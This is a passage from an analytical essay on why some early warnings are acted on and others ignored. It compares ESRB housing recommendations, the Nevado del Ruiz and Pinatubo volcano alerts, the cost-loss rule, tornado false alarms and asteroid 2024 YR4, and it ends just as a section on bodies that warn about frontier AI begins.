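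Denmark's grade fell from largely to partially compliant. Its households owed 241% of their income in 2021, the highest ratio in Europe, and the Board wanted tighter mortgage limits and larger down payments. At first the Danish authorities did not respond on these points, explaining that a caretaker government was in office after an election. They eventually said that falling house prices and existing rules made new measures unnecessary. The assessors pointed out that prices began to fall only after the period under review, and that the rules were older than the recommendation.

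In that exchange, the duty to reply didn't change Danish policy, but it made Denmark give a specific argument that outsiders could check and reject. After an ordinary warning, which requires no reply, outsiders might not have known why Denmark did nothing.

The 2023 report says that the six countries acted on 13 of 18 items, but its country chapters describe action on only 12. Of the other six items, Denmark took no measures on two, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden each took none on one, and the assessors didn't grade one for Finland.

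### Did the duty to reply make the difference?

The best evidence that it did comes from Austria and Germany. The Board warned Austria in 2016 and Germany in 2019, and in 2021 it judged that neither had done enough. Both announced new measures within about ten weeks of receiving a recommendation. In late November 2021, a week before Germany received its recommendation, the credit-rating agency Scope Ratings was still criticising the German central bank for a "wait-and-see approach". By Scope's figures, the buffers Germany announced that winter covered €22 billion of bank capital.

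But Germany's central bank has a vote on the Board, so it would have known that a recommendation was coming and may already have been working on the buffers. The danger had also grown. According to EU Reporter, German house prices rose by 13% in 2021, which would have worried a supervisor even without the Board's recommendation.

Other countries had also begun to act before they received their recommendations. Luxembourg's government had already proposed its law on mortgage limits, as Delano's *Lux faces medium term vulnerabilities real estate sector* reported in 2019. Denmark's buffer followed its own risk council's strategy of gradual increases, and the council was arguing for stronger banks in March 2019, three months before the recommendation. The Board may have hastened these measures, but it did not originate them.

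Recommendations, like warnings, go to the worst cases, because the Board sends them to countries where a warning has already failed. These countries start with bigger problems or more reluctant governments, so a simple comparison between countries would make recommendations look harmful. In the Board's 2022 assessment, reproduced in Unassuming Economist (2022), housing risk was high in four of the six countries that had received recommendations in 2019, but in only one of the five that had received warnings.

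The same rule can also make recommendations look more effective than they are. A country that gets one has already been warned, has had more time to prepare, and receives more specific advice, so any of these could explain why it acts, rather than the duty to reply. Canepa (2019), in *EU watchdog sounds alarm bell on housing market in 11 countries*, called warnings "an earlier stage of intervention", which is more accurate than treating warnings and recommendations as alternatives. To measure the effect of the duty to reply, the Board would have to send some countries a recommendation without an earlier warning, and others an equally detailed warning.

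Membership of the Board could affect compliance as much as the duty to reply does. A central bank governor who has voted for a recommendation can cite it at home to press a reluctant finance minister. Sudan's army and the RSF have no vote on warnings from the UN's genocide adviser, so the Board's compliance rate is a poor guide to what a duty to reply would achieve in Sudan.

Belgium offers some indirect evidence that a duty to reply can make a difference. The Board wanted binding limits, but the Belgian central bank instead issued guidance that lets banks exceed its lending standards if they explain why. The larger banks must send it a compliance report approved by their directors. The share of very large mortgages fell substantially. Austria also had non-binding standards, but its authorities found that more than half of new mortgages broke them, and replaced them with binding limits. Demanding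 explanations may have helped in Belgium, but Flanders also abolished a generous tax break for home buyers in early 2020, which could account for part of the change.

None of this shows that the recommendations made a crisis less likely or less severe. In 2022 the Board found that housing risks had persisted in five of the six countries despite their new measures. Annual house-price growth in the EU slowed from 10.2% in late 2021 to 3.6% in late 2022, but rising interest rates explain that better than anything the Board did. A crash would be the real test of the capital buffers, most of which took effect only in 2022 or 2023.

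### The US transport investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, train derailments and other transport accidents. It can't write safety rules, so it makes recommendations to those who can. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must reply to each one within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it. The Safety Board has long reported that recipients of all kinds accept roughly four in five of its recommendations.

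This is an impressive rate for a body with no power to regulate, but the duty to reply can't explain all of it. Many recommendations go to airlines, manufacturers and state governments, which, unlike the Secretary, have no legal duty to reply. The Safety Board also usually makes its recommendations after people have died, and can often point to a particular faulty part or procedure. It is much easier to persuade an official to replace a valve that has just caused a crash than to restrict mortgages during a boom because prices might fall.

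## Volcanoes and asteroids: advice that was ignored and advice that was followed

Unlike accident investigators, volcanologists have to make their case before the disaster, often to people who have never seen an eruption. In Colombia in 1985 and the Philippines in 1991, they could only advise, and civil or military officials decided whether anyone left. In Colombia, a fairly small eruption of Nevado del Ruiz killed about 23,000 people, nearly all in a town that geologists had mapped as lying in the path of the mud. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was one of the largest of the twentieth century, but it killed only a few hundred people because most of those in the greatest danger had left.

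### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Climbers began to report earthquakes and plumes of gas on Ruiz in December 1984. The volcano has an ice cap, and geologists feared that an eruption would melt part of it and send lahars, fast flows of mud and rock, down the river valleys. A lahar in 1845 had killed 1,000 people and crossed the ground where the town of Armero later stood, but nobody alive in 1985 remembered it. The National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, which draws on interviews by a study team that visited Colombia after the eruption, reports that the 1985 civil defence booklet on disasters described about a dozen hazards but left out volcanoes.

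On 7 October 1985, five weeks before the eruption, the national geological institute, INGEOMINAS, completed a preliminary hazard map. The accompanying report said that nobody could predict exactly when Ruiz would erupt, but that an eruption had a "100 percent chance" of causing catastrophic lahars. The map showed mud covering all of Armero. INGEOMINAS presented it to other national agencies in mid-October, and the emergency committee for Tolima, the region that includes Armero, reviewed it on 29 October. Local civil defence offices put copies on their walls. Geologists also sent a report to the Colombian Congress about a month before the eruption, according to the science magazine Eos.

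Saying the advice was ignored is a little unfair to some of the recipients. Colombia's civil defence agency spent 5.3 million pesos on radios, rations and other equipment (including body bags), counted the people living along the rivers, and sent volunteers to talk to them. But the volunteers didn't know how destructive a lahar could be. Members of Congress complained that these efforts might frighten the public, though the study team found no evidence that they had.

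Nobody evacuated Armero in advance. Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, concluded that the government had on the whole acted responsibly but was unwilling to accept the economic or political damage from an early evacuation or a false alarm. He called the catastrophe "a calculated risk".

The last chance to evacuate came on 13 November. Ruiz threw up a column of ash at about 3 p.m., and the regional director of INGEOMINAS recommended preparing to evacuate. The Tolima committee met at 5 p.m. and named the towns that should get ready. At about 7.30 p.m. the Red Cross in the regional capital reportedly radioed its Armero office and ordered an evacuation, but the National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) found no reports of a systematic effort to warn residents. According to some accounts, radio announcers and a priest told people to stay calm and indoors.

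The main eruption began just after nine. Civil defence officials closer to the volcano reported it at about 9.45, but the regional director couldn't reach Armero by radio. The lahar arrived sometime after eleven. The mayor had reportedly expected the mud to move slowly, and by some accounts he was telling someone over his ham radio that he didn't see much danger when the lahar swept him away. Local officials may have had as much as an hour and three-quarters to sound an alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in under half an hour.

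Estimates of the deaths in Armero range from 20,000 to 24,000. Another lahar killed up to 1,800 people near Chinchiná, on the other side of the volcano (National Research Council, *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America*, 1991).

### Pinatubo, 1991

Pinatubo had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began on 2 April 1991. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) recommended that everyone within 10 kilometres leave, and about 5,000 Aetas, the indigenous people of the mountain, moved into camps. Scientists from the US Geological Survey (USGS) arrived later that month. The joint team didn't think it could promise a specific prediction, so on 13 May it introduced a five-level alert scale. This account comes from *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, who were members of that team.

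| Date | Alert level | Official meaning | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 2 | Magma probably rising, "could eventually lead to an eruption" | Civil and military authorities began contingency plans |
| 5 June | 3 | "Eruption possible within 2 weeks" if the trend continued | About 10,000 Aetas moved to camps |
| 7 June | 4 | "Eruption possible within 24 hours" | Zambales province ordered evacuation to 20 km on the west side |
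| 9 June | 5 | "Eruption in progress" | More villages left, and 14,500 Americans left Clark Air Base the next day |

The alerts went to the national Office of Civil Defense, the regional and provincial disaster councils, and the Philippine air force command at Clark, a large US base beside the volcano. USGS scientists passed the alerts informally to American commanders. President Corazon Aquino and her cabinet received a hazard map on 23 May. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues describe in *People's Response to Eruption Warning* how PHIVOLCS recommended the evacuation radius around the summit and disaster councils or local officials gave the orders to leave.

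The system did not work smoothly. Journalists took "possible within 24 hours" as a prediction and complained when a day passed without a big explosion. The mayor of nearby Angeles City accused the Americans of overreacting. The alert was raised to Level 5 by mistake, after observers misidentified a cloud of ash as a pyroclastic flow (a fast avalanche of hot ash and gas). Punongbayan and colleagues think the mistake helped, because it persuaded more people to flee before the large explosions began on 12 June.

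The eruption peaked on 15 June, after more than 60,000 people had left. Between 200 and 300 people died. About 180 of them were killed by collapsing roofs, after rain from a typhoon soaked the ash and made it much heavier. The scientists admit they underplayed this danger. The warnings also failed to reach many people. In a survey of 234 residents, 29% said they had learned of the danger only by seeing the explosions of 12 June.

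The Armero disaster contributed to this success. After the Ruiz eruption, the French volcanologist Maurice Krafft made a video showing what lahars and pyroclastic flows do to houses and people. The Pinatubo team showed an advance copy to everyone from Aquino to villagers, and it persuaded some sceptics.

The team was also lucky in how Pinatubo behaved. In Live Science's *Pinatubo*, the USGS geologist Richard Hoblitt says the unrest built up at about the right pace for people to react. Pinatubo went from its first explosions to its climactic eruption in under eleven weeks. At Ruiz, the unrest lasted almost a year, and geologists who climbed to the summit the day before the disaster saw no clear sign that an eruption was imminent.

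### Where the figure of 5,000 lives comes from

The two agencies that made the forecasts also estimated the number of lives saved. Their estimate, given in the USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997), is at least 5,000 and perhaps as many as 20,000. The paper explains who was in danger but doesn't show a calculation. About 20,000 Aetas lived on slopes that the eruption devastated, and all but about 20 got out. More than 15,000 Americans left Clark, where some roofs later collapsed. Many lowlanders moved away or sheltered in stronger buildings.

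It is hard to estimate how many people would have left anyway. The agencies say that the earthquakes and steam might have driven some Aetas away, but that most would have stayed. Taken literally, that implies more than 10,000 lives saved among the Aetas alone. However, the large explosions of 12 June, three days before the climax of the eruption, would have driven many people off the mountain even without a warning. Punongbayan and colleagues make the bolder claim that more than 20,000 people "escaped certain death", which seems to assume that nobody would otherwise have fled.

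The lower figure is easy to believe, because it requires only that a quarter of the Aetas would still have been on the slopes on 15 June without the evacuation, or fewer if the evacuation also saved people in the lowlands. Credit belongs to both the forecasts and the officials who acted on them.

### The cost-loss rule

Officials at both volcanoes had to decide whether to pay for an evacuation that might prove unnecessary. The standard answer is the cost-loss rule. If *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* is the loss that acting would avoid and *C* is the cost of acting, then it's worth acting when

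*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *L*.

At Pinatubo, governments and charities spent about $40 million to move, house and feed people. The USGS mentions cost-benefit studies that have valued a life at $100,000 to $1 million. At $100,000 per life, saving 5,000 lives is worth $500 million, so evacuating makes sense if the chance of a deadly eruption is above 8% (40 / 500). At $1 million per life, the threshold is 0.8%.

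Suppose that officials face ten such volcanoes, each with a 10% chance of a deadly eruption, and use the low value. They should evacuate all ten. This costs $400 million, and on average one volcano erupts, so they avoid a loss of $500 million and come out $100 million ahead. The other nine evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary, and newspapers will say so each time. Because even a worthwhile policy produces this many false alarms, a government that has never had one is probably waiting too long to evacuate.

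Evacuations can cause deaths as well as cost money. By PHIVOLCS's count, reported by Rappler, 353 people died of diseases in Pinatubo's evacuation centres, more than the eruption itself killed. If every evacuation caused 353 deaths and saved 5,000 people when the volcano erupted, evacuating would on average kill more people than it saved whenever the chance of eruption was below about 7%, however highly we value a life. But 353 deaths is too high an estimate for a false alarm, because people can go home afterwards, and many at Pinatubo had no homes to go back to.

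An alert scale makes the choice easier by splitting it into stages. In mid-May the scientists put the chance of pyroclastic flows reaching Clark and killing thousands in the coming months at about 3%, with an uncertainty of at least a factor of ten either way. American officers found that risk unacceptable. They started planning an evacuation but didn't empty the base at once. The planning took few resources, and it let them move 14,500 people in a day when the alert rose.

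By this rule, the decision not to evacuate Armero looks bad. I know of no cost estimate for evacuating the town, but Pinatubo's evacuation cost roughly $650 per person. At that rate, moving Armero's 30,000 people would have cost about $20 million. With 22,000 lives valued at $100,000 each, the threshold for evacuating is a probability of just under 1%. In August, INGEOMINAS had said that earthquakes like those at Ruiz accompany large eruptions about a quarter of the time.

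That figure came with no date, which made it hard to act on, since nobody can keep a town empty forever. But even a 25% chance spread evenly over a year is about 2% a month, enough to justify evacuating for a month at that price. By the evening of 13 November the choice was much simpler, because a false alarm would have meant one night on high ground in the rain.

### Do false alarms stop people listening?

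The rule ignores the possibility that each false alarm may make people less likely to leave next time. If it does, officials should set a higher threshold. Most of the evidence on this effect comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about 75% of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across areas with different false-alarm rates. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that they found "strong evidence" that tornadoes kill and injure more people where the recent local rate is higher. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether they took shelter.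 People didn't know the rate, and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Oddly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

Each study has a weakness. People may say in a survey that they take shelter when they don't. Deaths are a more reliable measure, but places with many false alarms may also have more deaths because their houses are flimsier or their storms are harder to see. It's also unclear how the local false-alarm rate could change residents' behaviour if they don't know it, unless they react to particular false alarms without keeping count. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, called the earlier research "incomplete and inconclusive", and it still looks that way. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) accepts that frequent false alarms weaken the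 response over time, but adds that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open.

False alarms might do more harm with volcanoes than with tornadoes, because sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, whereas an evacuation can make a farmer lose a harvest. The limited evidence from Pinatubo is mixed. Some Aetas who left in April went home when nothing happened, but left again in June. A nun who worked with them told the scientists that the Aetas would happily accept early warnings and worried more about late ones. However, PHIVOLCS kept the alert at Level 5 for months in 1992 while a lava dome grew out of sight in the crater, and Punongbayan and colleagues think PHIVOLCS probably lost some of the trust it had earned as a result.

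Early evacuation would still be justified despite a modest loss of trust when the threshold for evacuating is as low as it was at Armero. Fear of a false alarm seems to have done more harm there than any false alarm could have.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, has agreed in advance to issue a notice when an object more than about 10 metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth. Unlike a famine classification, this threshold depends entirely on a forecast.

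Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide, in December 2024. Its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1% the following month, and the network issued its notice on 29 January 2025, the first any asteroid had triggered, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. An impact on a city would have released as much energy as several atomic bombs (Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*). The chance peaked at 3.1% in February, and further observations ruled out the 2032 impact before the end of that month.

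The estimated chance of an asteroid hitting Earth can rise and then drop to zero without astronomers having made a mistake. Suppose they know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, sits on that line. The chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Further observations will probably shorten the line until Earth is no longer on it, and the chance then drops to zero.

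Even at the peak estimate of the risk, 31 out of 32 such asteroids would miss. A 1% trigger therefore produces a false alarm nearly every time, but the cost-loss rule still supports it because the first response takes so few resources. Telescopes around the world followed 2024 YR4, and astronomers obtained emergency time on the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed it in March 2025. They might well have done much of this without a formal notice, since an asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting Earth interests astronomers anyway. The episode is a good test of the trigger, but it is weak evidence of whether governments would act, because they never had to decide whether to pay for a mission to deflect the asteroid.

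When the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025, it still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. Debris from such an impact could have endangered satellites and astronauts. Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see the asteroid again, but one team found two short windows in February 2026 when the Webb telescope might be able to observe it, ESA reports. Webb observed it on 18 and 26 February (AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026)), and NASA ruled out a lunar impact on 5 March, according to EarthSky. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* predicts that the asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800.

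## What separates the warnings that were acted on from those that were not

The table compares seventeen warnings or sets of warnings. The last column gives the highest level of effect (attention, stated policy, action or lives) that the evidence supports crediting to the warning, so recipients sometimes did more than it shows. The "first useful step" is the least demanding step that would have helped, and identifying it takes some judgment.

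| Warning | Recipient | Trigger | Duty to reply | First useful step and its cost | Did someone powerful gain from inaction? | What the recipient did | Level supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994: UN force commander | UN peacekeeping department | None | No | Seizing militia weapons, at the risk of a fight | Yes, the planners of the genocide | Refused permission | Attention |
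| Darfur, 2003–04: UN coordinator | UN political department, Western governments | None | No | Diplomatic pressure, at the risk of upsetting peace talks | Yes, Sudan's government | Put the peace talks first | Attention |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11: UN advisers | Secretary-General, Security Council | None | No | 2,000 more troops for an existing mission | Yes, President Gbagbo | Approved the troops, strengthened the mandate | Stated policy |
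| Ethiopia, 2020: UN advisers | Secretary-General, Security Council | None | No | A formal Council debate, which costs little | Yes, Ethiopia's government | Talked informally, later issued a press statement | Attention |
| El Fasher, 2023–25: Yale lab | Britain, US, Security Council | None | No | Pressure on the UAE, at the risk of losing influence there | Yes, the RSF | Passed a resolution, didn't enforce it | Stated policy (lives, if one anonymous source is right) |
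| Somalia, 2010–11: FEWS NET and others | Donors | None for donors, who waited for a famine declaration | No | Early aid, hundreds of millions of dollars | Arguably, governments fighting al-Shabaab | Gave little for 11 months, then a lot | Action, late |
| Somalia, 2017 and 2022: FEWS NET and others | Donors | None for donors | No | Early aid, hundreds of millions of dollars | Less clearly than in 2011 | Paid before any declaration | Lives, probably |
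| Zamzam, 2024: Famine Review Committee | Sudan's government, donors | Famine thresholds | No | Reopening a border crossing, cheap in money | Yes, Sudan's army | Denied the famine, reopened the crossing | Action, probably |
| Gaza, 2025: Famine Review Committee | Israel, donors | Famine thresholds | No | Letting in more food | Disputed, since Israel denied a policy of starvation | Israel rejected the finding | Attention |
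| COVID-19, January 2020: WHO | All governments | Treaty criteria, no number | Only for stricter travel measures | Testing and contact tracing | No | Many restricted travel, most did little else until March | Action, often against the advice |
| Ebola, 2014 and 2026: WHO | All governments, donors | Treaty criteria, no number | Only for stricter travel measures | Staff, beds and pay for health workers | No | Large but late help in 2014, some help within days in 2026 | Action, probably |
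| Future pandemics, 2019: Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | Heads of government, donors | None | No | Years of spending on health systems | No | Kept international funding roughly flat | None shown |
| Housing, 2016 and 2019: ESRB warnings | 13 countries | None, the Board votes | No | Bank capital or mortgage limits | Borrowers and lenders, while the boom lasted | Eight did too little, in the Board's view | Action, in a few countries |
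| Housing, 2019 and 2021: ESRB recommendations | 8 countries | None, the Board votes | Yes | Bank capital or mortgage limits | Borrowers and lenders, while the boom lasted | Four of the five asked raised bank capital, two of eight set new binding mortgage limits | Action |
| Nevado del Ruiz, 1985: INGEOMINAS | National and regional officials | None | No | Moving Armero's people uphill for a night | No | Bought radios, counted residents, evacuated nobody in advance | Action, but minor |
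| Pinatubo, 1991: PHIVOLCS and USGS | Civil and military authorities | Five-level alert scale | No | Evacuation plans, which took some officers' time | No | Ordered evacuations, and over 60,000 people left | Lives |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4, 2025: asteroid warning network | Space agencies, governments | 1% chance of impact | No | Telescope time | No | Observed it until the risk disappeared | Action, though astronomers might have acted anyway |

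In six of these cases, all in violent conflicts, someone powerful clearly gained from inaction. The evidence supports a finding of practical action in only one of them, the reopening of the border crossing after the Zamzam finding. In six other cases, no one obviously gained from inaction, and five of those reached action or better. The second group's record is weaker than that count suggests, because governments often responded to COVID-19 by doing what WHO had advised against, the action at Ruiz was mostly preparation for a disaster that officials then let happen, and only astronomers had to act on the asteroid warning.

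### Do recipients lack the will to act?

Hehir (2015) argues that preventing atrocities depends on the political will of states, particularly the five permanent members of the Security Council. McLoughlin and colleagues also blame a lack of will for recent failures. This explanation can be tested only if "will" means something an outsider could check beforehand, such as whether the recipient of the warning stood to lose by acting.

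Political will, defined that way, explains the conflicts fairly well and even helps explain which warnings governments believed. McLoughlin and colleagues describe two British statements on Darfur, issued a month apart, that were almost identical except that "armed groups" became "tribal groups" in the second. A US State Department official called the war a "standard African civil war". Both descriptions suited governments that were concentrating on peace talks elsewhere in Sudan.

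Political will explains other cases less well. No Colombian official wanted mud to bury Armero. Donors to Somalia paid much sooner in 2017 than in 2011, but saying that they had more will to act doesn't explain why. Sudan's army apparently had a reason to keep the Adre crossing closed, but reopened it anyway.

Officials without bad motives may also be reluctant to act on warnings. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, reviewed psychological research on how people judge risks, excluding wishful thinking and other errors that come from personal motives. He concluded that analysts will tend to overestimate risks, while policymakers will tend to prefer the chance of a large loss later to a certain smaller loss now. Suppose a minister can pay $40 million today or run a 10% chance of losing $500 million. Under the cost-loss rule, the minister should pay because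 the expected loss is $50 million, but many people would take the gamble.

I don't think this is a full explanation, because people also buy fire insurance, which means accepting a small, certain loss to avoid a large, unlikely one. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that people overweight small probabilities. If so, the bias could even reverse for the rarest catastrophes.

Woocher's point about memory fits the cases better. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall or imagine one like it, and policymakers, who have less time than analysts to study the evidence, may rely on this shortcut more. In several of the better responses, recipients had a recent disaster in mind. Donors to Somalia in 2017 remembered 2011, South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam remembered SARS or MERS, and the team at Pinatubo had the example of Armero. Meyer adds Macedonia in 2001,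 where recent lessons from Kosovo helped efforts to prevent ethnic conflict. At Ruiz, by contrast, the last comparable mudflow had been in 1845.

Memories of past crises can also hold governments back. UN officials in 1994 were thinking of a disastrous intervention in Somalia, and European officials in early 2020 had plans based on influenza, according to Meyer. These analogies are easy to find afterwards, since almost every government has some past disaster it could have learned from, and nobody keeps a list of the disasters that officials remembered and ignored.

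### Do warnings persuade badly?

In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto argue that the usual account blames recipients too much. They studied in depth the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and compared how warnings fared in the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They included warnings from diplomats and intelligence analysts inside governments as well as from journalists and campaign groups, which researchers had mostly studied separately.

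Meyer reports that the most effective warners tended to have a good professional record and the decision-maker's personal trust, earned through earlier contact. They also tended to understand the decision-maker's agenda, share the same broad political outlook, and be willing to take some professional risk.

He advises warners to state how likely the harm is, when it might come and how large it could be, and to include options that the recipient could act on today. Saying why the recipient should care also helps. One of the most successful warnings the researchers found described how a conflict would affect evangelical Christian voters and the government's electoral chances. The main lesson on timing is that officials reason from recent cases, so a warner should explain how the new danger resembles or differs from the last one.

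Much of this is good advice for a diplomat or a lobbyist, but an international body would struggle to follow some of it. It can't share the political outlook of every government it warns, and a UN adviser who brought up a president's re-election would soon lose the trust of everyone else. Recommending action is also risky. Meyer notes that warners can lose credibility by proposing something officials consider politically impossible, and the Yale lab's request for a UN brigade may have had that effect.

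FEWS NET's private messages to USAID before the 2022 funding increase fit the theory best. USAID paid for the network, knew its record, and had an obvious way to respond by sending money. El Fasher is the hardest case for the theory to explain, because the Yale lab gave specific warnings, often in person, and suggested responses. Doubts about the lab's credibility can't explain why officials asked it to publish evidence against the UAE and then didn't confront the UAE themselves.

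Clearer warnings also can't explain why donors did better in Somalia in 2017 than in 2011, or why governments responded so differently to COVID-19.

Nor does the book dismiss the recipient's part. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, the concluding chapter, list six main factors:

1. How hard the particular conflict was to diagnose.
2. How much the recipient had at stake politically in the country.
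3. The abilities and credibility of the officials who warned from inside.
4. How far a small group of capable, credible outsiders got involved.
5. How many other issues competed for attention.
6. Which policy the recipient already favoured.

Only the third and fourth factors are mainly about the warners. Meyer accepts that the main explanation may be that decision-makers can't deal with uncomfortable advice. Six factors is also a lot to draw from four conflicts. Pairing each conflict with each of the six governments and organisations gives at most 24 cases, and these aren't independent, because British and German officials read many of the same reports.

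### Hindsight, ambiguity and lack of time

The chapter on Rwanda, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), disputes that governments had plenty of clear, early warnings of the genocide and lacked only the will to act. It distinguishes an indication, such as a report of a massacre, from a warning that worse is coming. Most of the sources that other writers cite as warnings contained no such warning. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, partly explains the mistake.

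This is a serious problem for anyone who counts ignored warnings, but it doesn't apply to Dallaire's cable from Rwanda in January 1994, because the people who received it could see at the time that it was unusual. According to McLoughlin and colleagues, at least one official in New York put the cable in a special "black box" used to separate grave messages from routine ones.

Hindsight also matters less when a body publishes dated warnings, because anyone can check what it said at the time. Famine bulletins, WHO declarations, volcanic alerts and most of the Yale lab's reports are public and dated. The gap between warning and response persists in several of those cases, so hindsight alone doesn't explain it.

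Even a well-worded warning can fail. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that reorganising intelligence services can't prevent strategic surprise, because the evidence is ambiguous, leaders have little time, and they often dismiss correct estimates. Fixing one problem also tends to create another. He cites a US Senate committee that blamed the failure to foresee the 1974 Cyprus crisis partly on officials who preferred the latest raw reports to careful analysis. Before the attack on Israel in October 1973, analysts largely made the opposite mistake, disregarding warning signs because they trusted finished assessments that war was unlikely. A rule telling officials to trust finished analysis would have helped with Cyprus but done harm in 1973.

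Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the US National Security Council staff he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work. Suppose, for illustration, that a minister gets 50 serious warnings a year, two of which will prove right, and has time to deal properly with ten. Choosing at random would give each true warning a 20% chance of getting attention. If skilled staff triple that chance to 60%, the minister will still miss at least one of the two true warnings in about 64% of years, assuming the two choices are independent.

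So even competent, well-meaning officials can miss some warnings. This excuse is weaker for El Fasher, where the same warning was repeated for more than two years and specialist teams existed to receive it.

### Do successes go unseen?

Grabo writes in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings may go unnoticed even inside the government, because people can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. A successful warning can even damage the warner's credibility. Betts reports that Israel's military command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. Because the attack he expected in May never came, the chief of staff couldn't persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. If Egypt had planned to attack in May but cancelled because Israel looked ready, the chief of staff would have lost credibility even though his warning had worked.

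Doubters can be right most of the time with very little skill. Betts quotes a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 and dismissed every prediction of war. He boasted that "I was only wrong twice," but those two errors were the world wars.

Part of the contrast in the table between volcanoes and atrocities could come from what outsiders are able to see. Pinatubo erupted whether or not anybody left, so observers could see the empty villages under the ash and estimate who would have been in them. The droughts in Somalia also came regardless of aid. When a massacre is prevented, observers have no such event from which to estimate who would have been harmed.

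Hidden successes are probably not a large part of the explanation, since even former insiders at the UN's genocide office said it had little influence. Successes elsewhere also wouldn't change what happened in Darfur or El Fasher.

Complete lists of warnings are better than guessing, and a few exist. By rough measures, the ESRB's housing warnings and the famine findings from 2011 to 2022 succeeded less than half the time, while the US transport investigators' recommendations succeeded about 80% of the time. These rates measure different things and don't show that the warnings caused the responses, but they make it hard to believe either that governments nearly always ignore warnings or that most warnings succeed unnoticed.

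### What an early-warning body can change

A body can usually choose how it words its warnings and what triggers them, and it has some choice over whom it addresses. It can cultivate access to decision-makers but can't give itself the right to attend their meetings. In 2013 the UN began a reform that included regular Security Council briefings on emerging risks, but McLoughlin and colleagues report that the UN later dropped the briefings. Recipients have a duty to reply only if a law creates one. The body has almost no control over the recipient's interests and power, or over most of the burden of acting.

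| Condition | Can the body change it? | Cases that support it | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wording, with dates or stages | Yes | Pinatubo | El Fasher, Somalia 2010–11 |
| An addressee who trusts the warner | Partly | Somalia 2022, Pinatubo | El Fasher |
| A trigger fixed in advance | Usually | Pinatubo, 2024 YR4 | Gaza |
| Access to the deciding body | Partly | ESRB recommendations | Denmark's reply to the ESRB |
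| A duty to reply | No | Germany and Austria in 2021 | Denmark's reply to the ESRB |
| Nobody powerful gains from inaction | No | Pinatubo, 2024 YR4, Ebola | Ruiz, the Monitoring Board |
| A cheap first step | Partly | Pinatubo, 2024 YR4, Zamzam | Ethiopia, Ruiz |
| A recipient able to act alone | No | Pinatubo, Somalia 2022, Germany and Austria in 2021 | Most governments in early 2020 |
| Memory of a recent disaster | Partly | Pinatubo, Somalia 2017, East Asia in 2020 | Rwanda |

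At most three clear cases support any one condition, and Pinatubo supports seven of the nine. Nearly everything was favourable at Pinatubo, so we can't tell from that case which conditions mattered. Some conditions also occur together, as access and the duty to reply do at the ESRB.

Comparisons are more informative when the cases differ in fewer ways, as with the early and late responders to COVID-19, the donors to Somalia in 2011 and 2017, and the Security Council's handling of Côte d'Ivoire and Ethiopia. In all three comparisons, the differences that stand out are in the recipients' memory of past crises, their power, or what they stood to lose by acting, and the wording of the warnings explains little.

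None of these comparisons changes the wording while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show that wording is unimportant. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving officials the same facts in differently written warnings and asking what they would do. The test would measure intentions instead of action, but it would still be better evidence about wording than these comparisons, which cover only four conflicts and a volcano.

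A warning body can influence some conditions that seem fixed. The Pinatubo team's video showed people who had no memory of an eruption what one could do, and the team's alert scale made it easier for officials to take a first step. The risk is that officials take an easy step instead of ordering an evacuation, as happened at Ruiz. The early plans at Pinatubo saved lives because officials went on to order people out as the alert level rose.

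## The bodies that warn about frontier AI, and what followed their warnings

People who warn about frontier AI usually can't examine the most capable models unless the firms that own them agree, whereas volcanologists could put instruments on Pinatubo without a company's permission. New AI models also appear every few months. Several of the warning bodies are new too. The UN's panel and the EU's both started work in 2026, so their record covers less than a year.

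| Body | Task | Members | Access to models | Form of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
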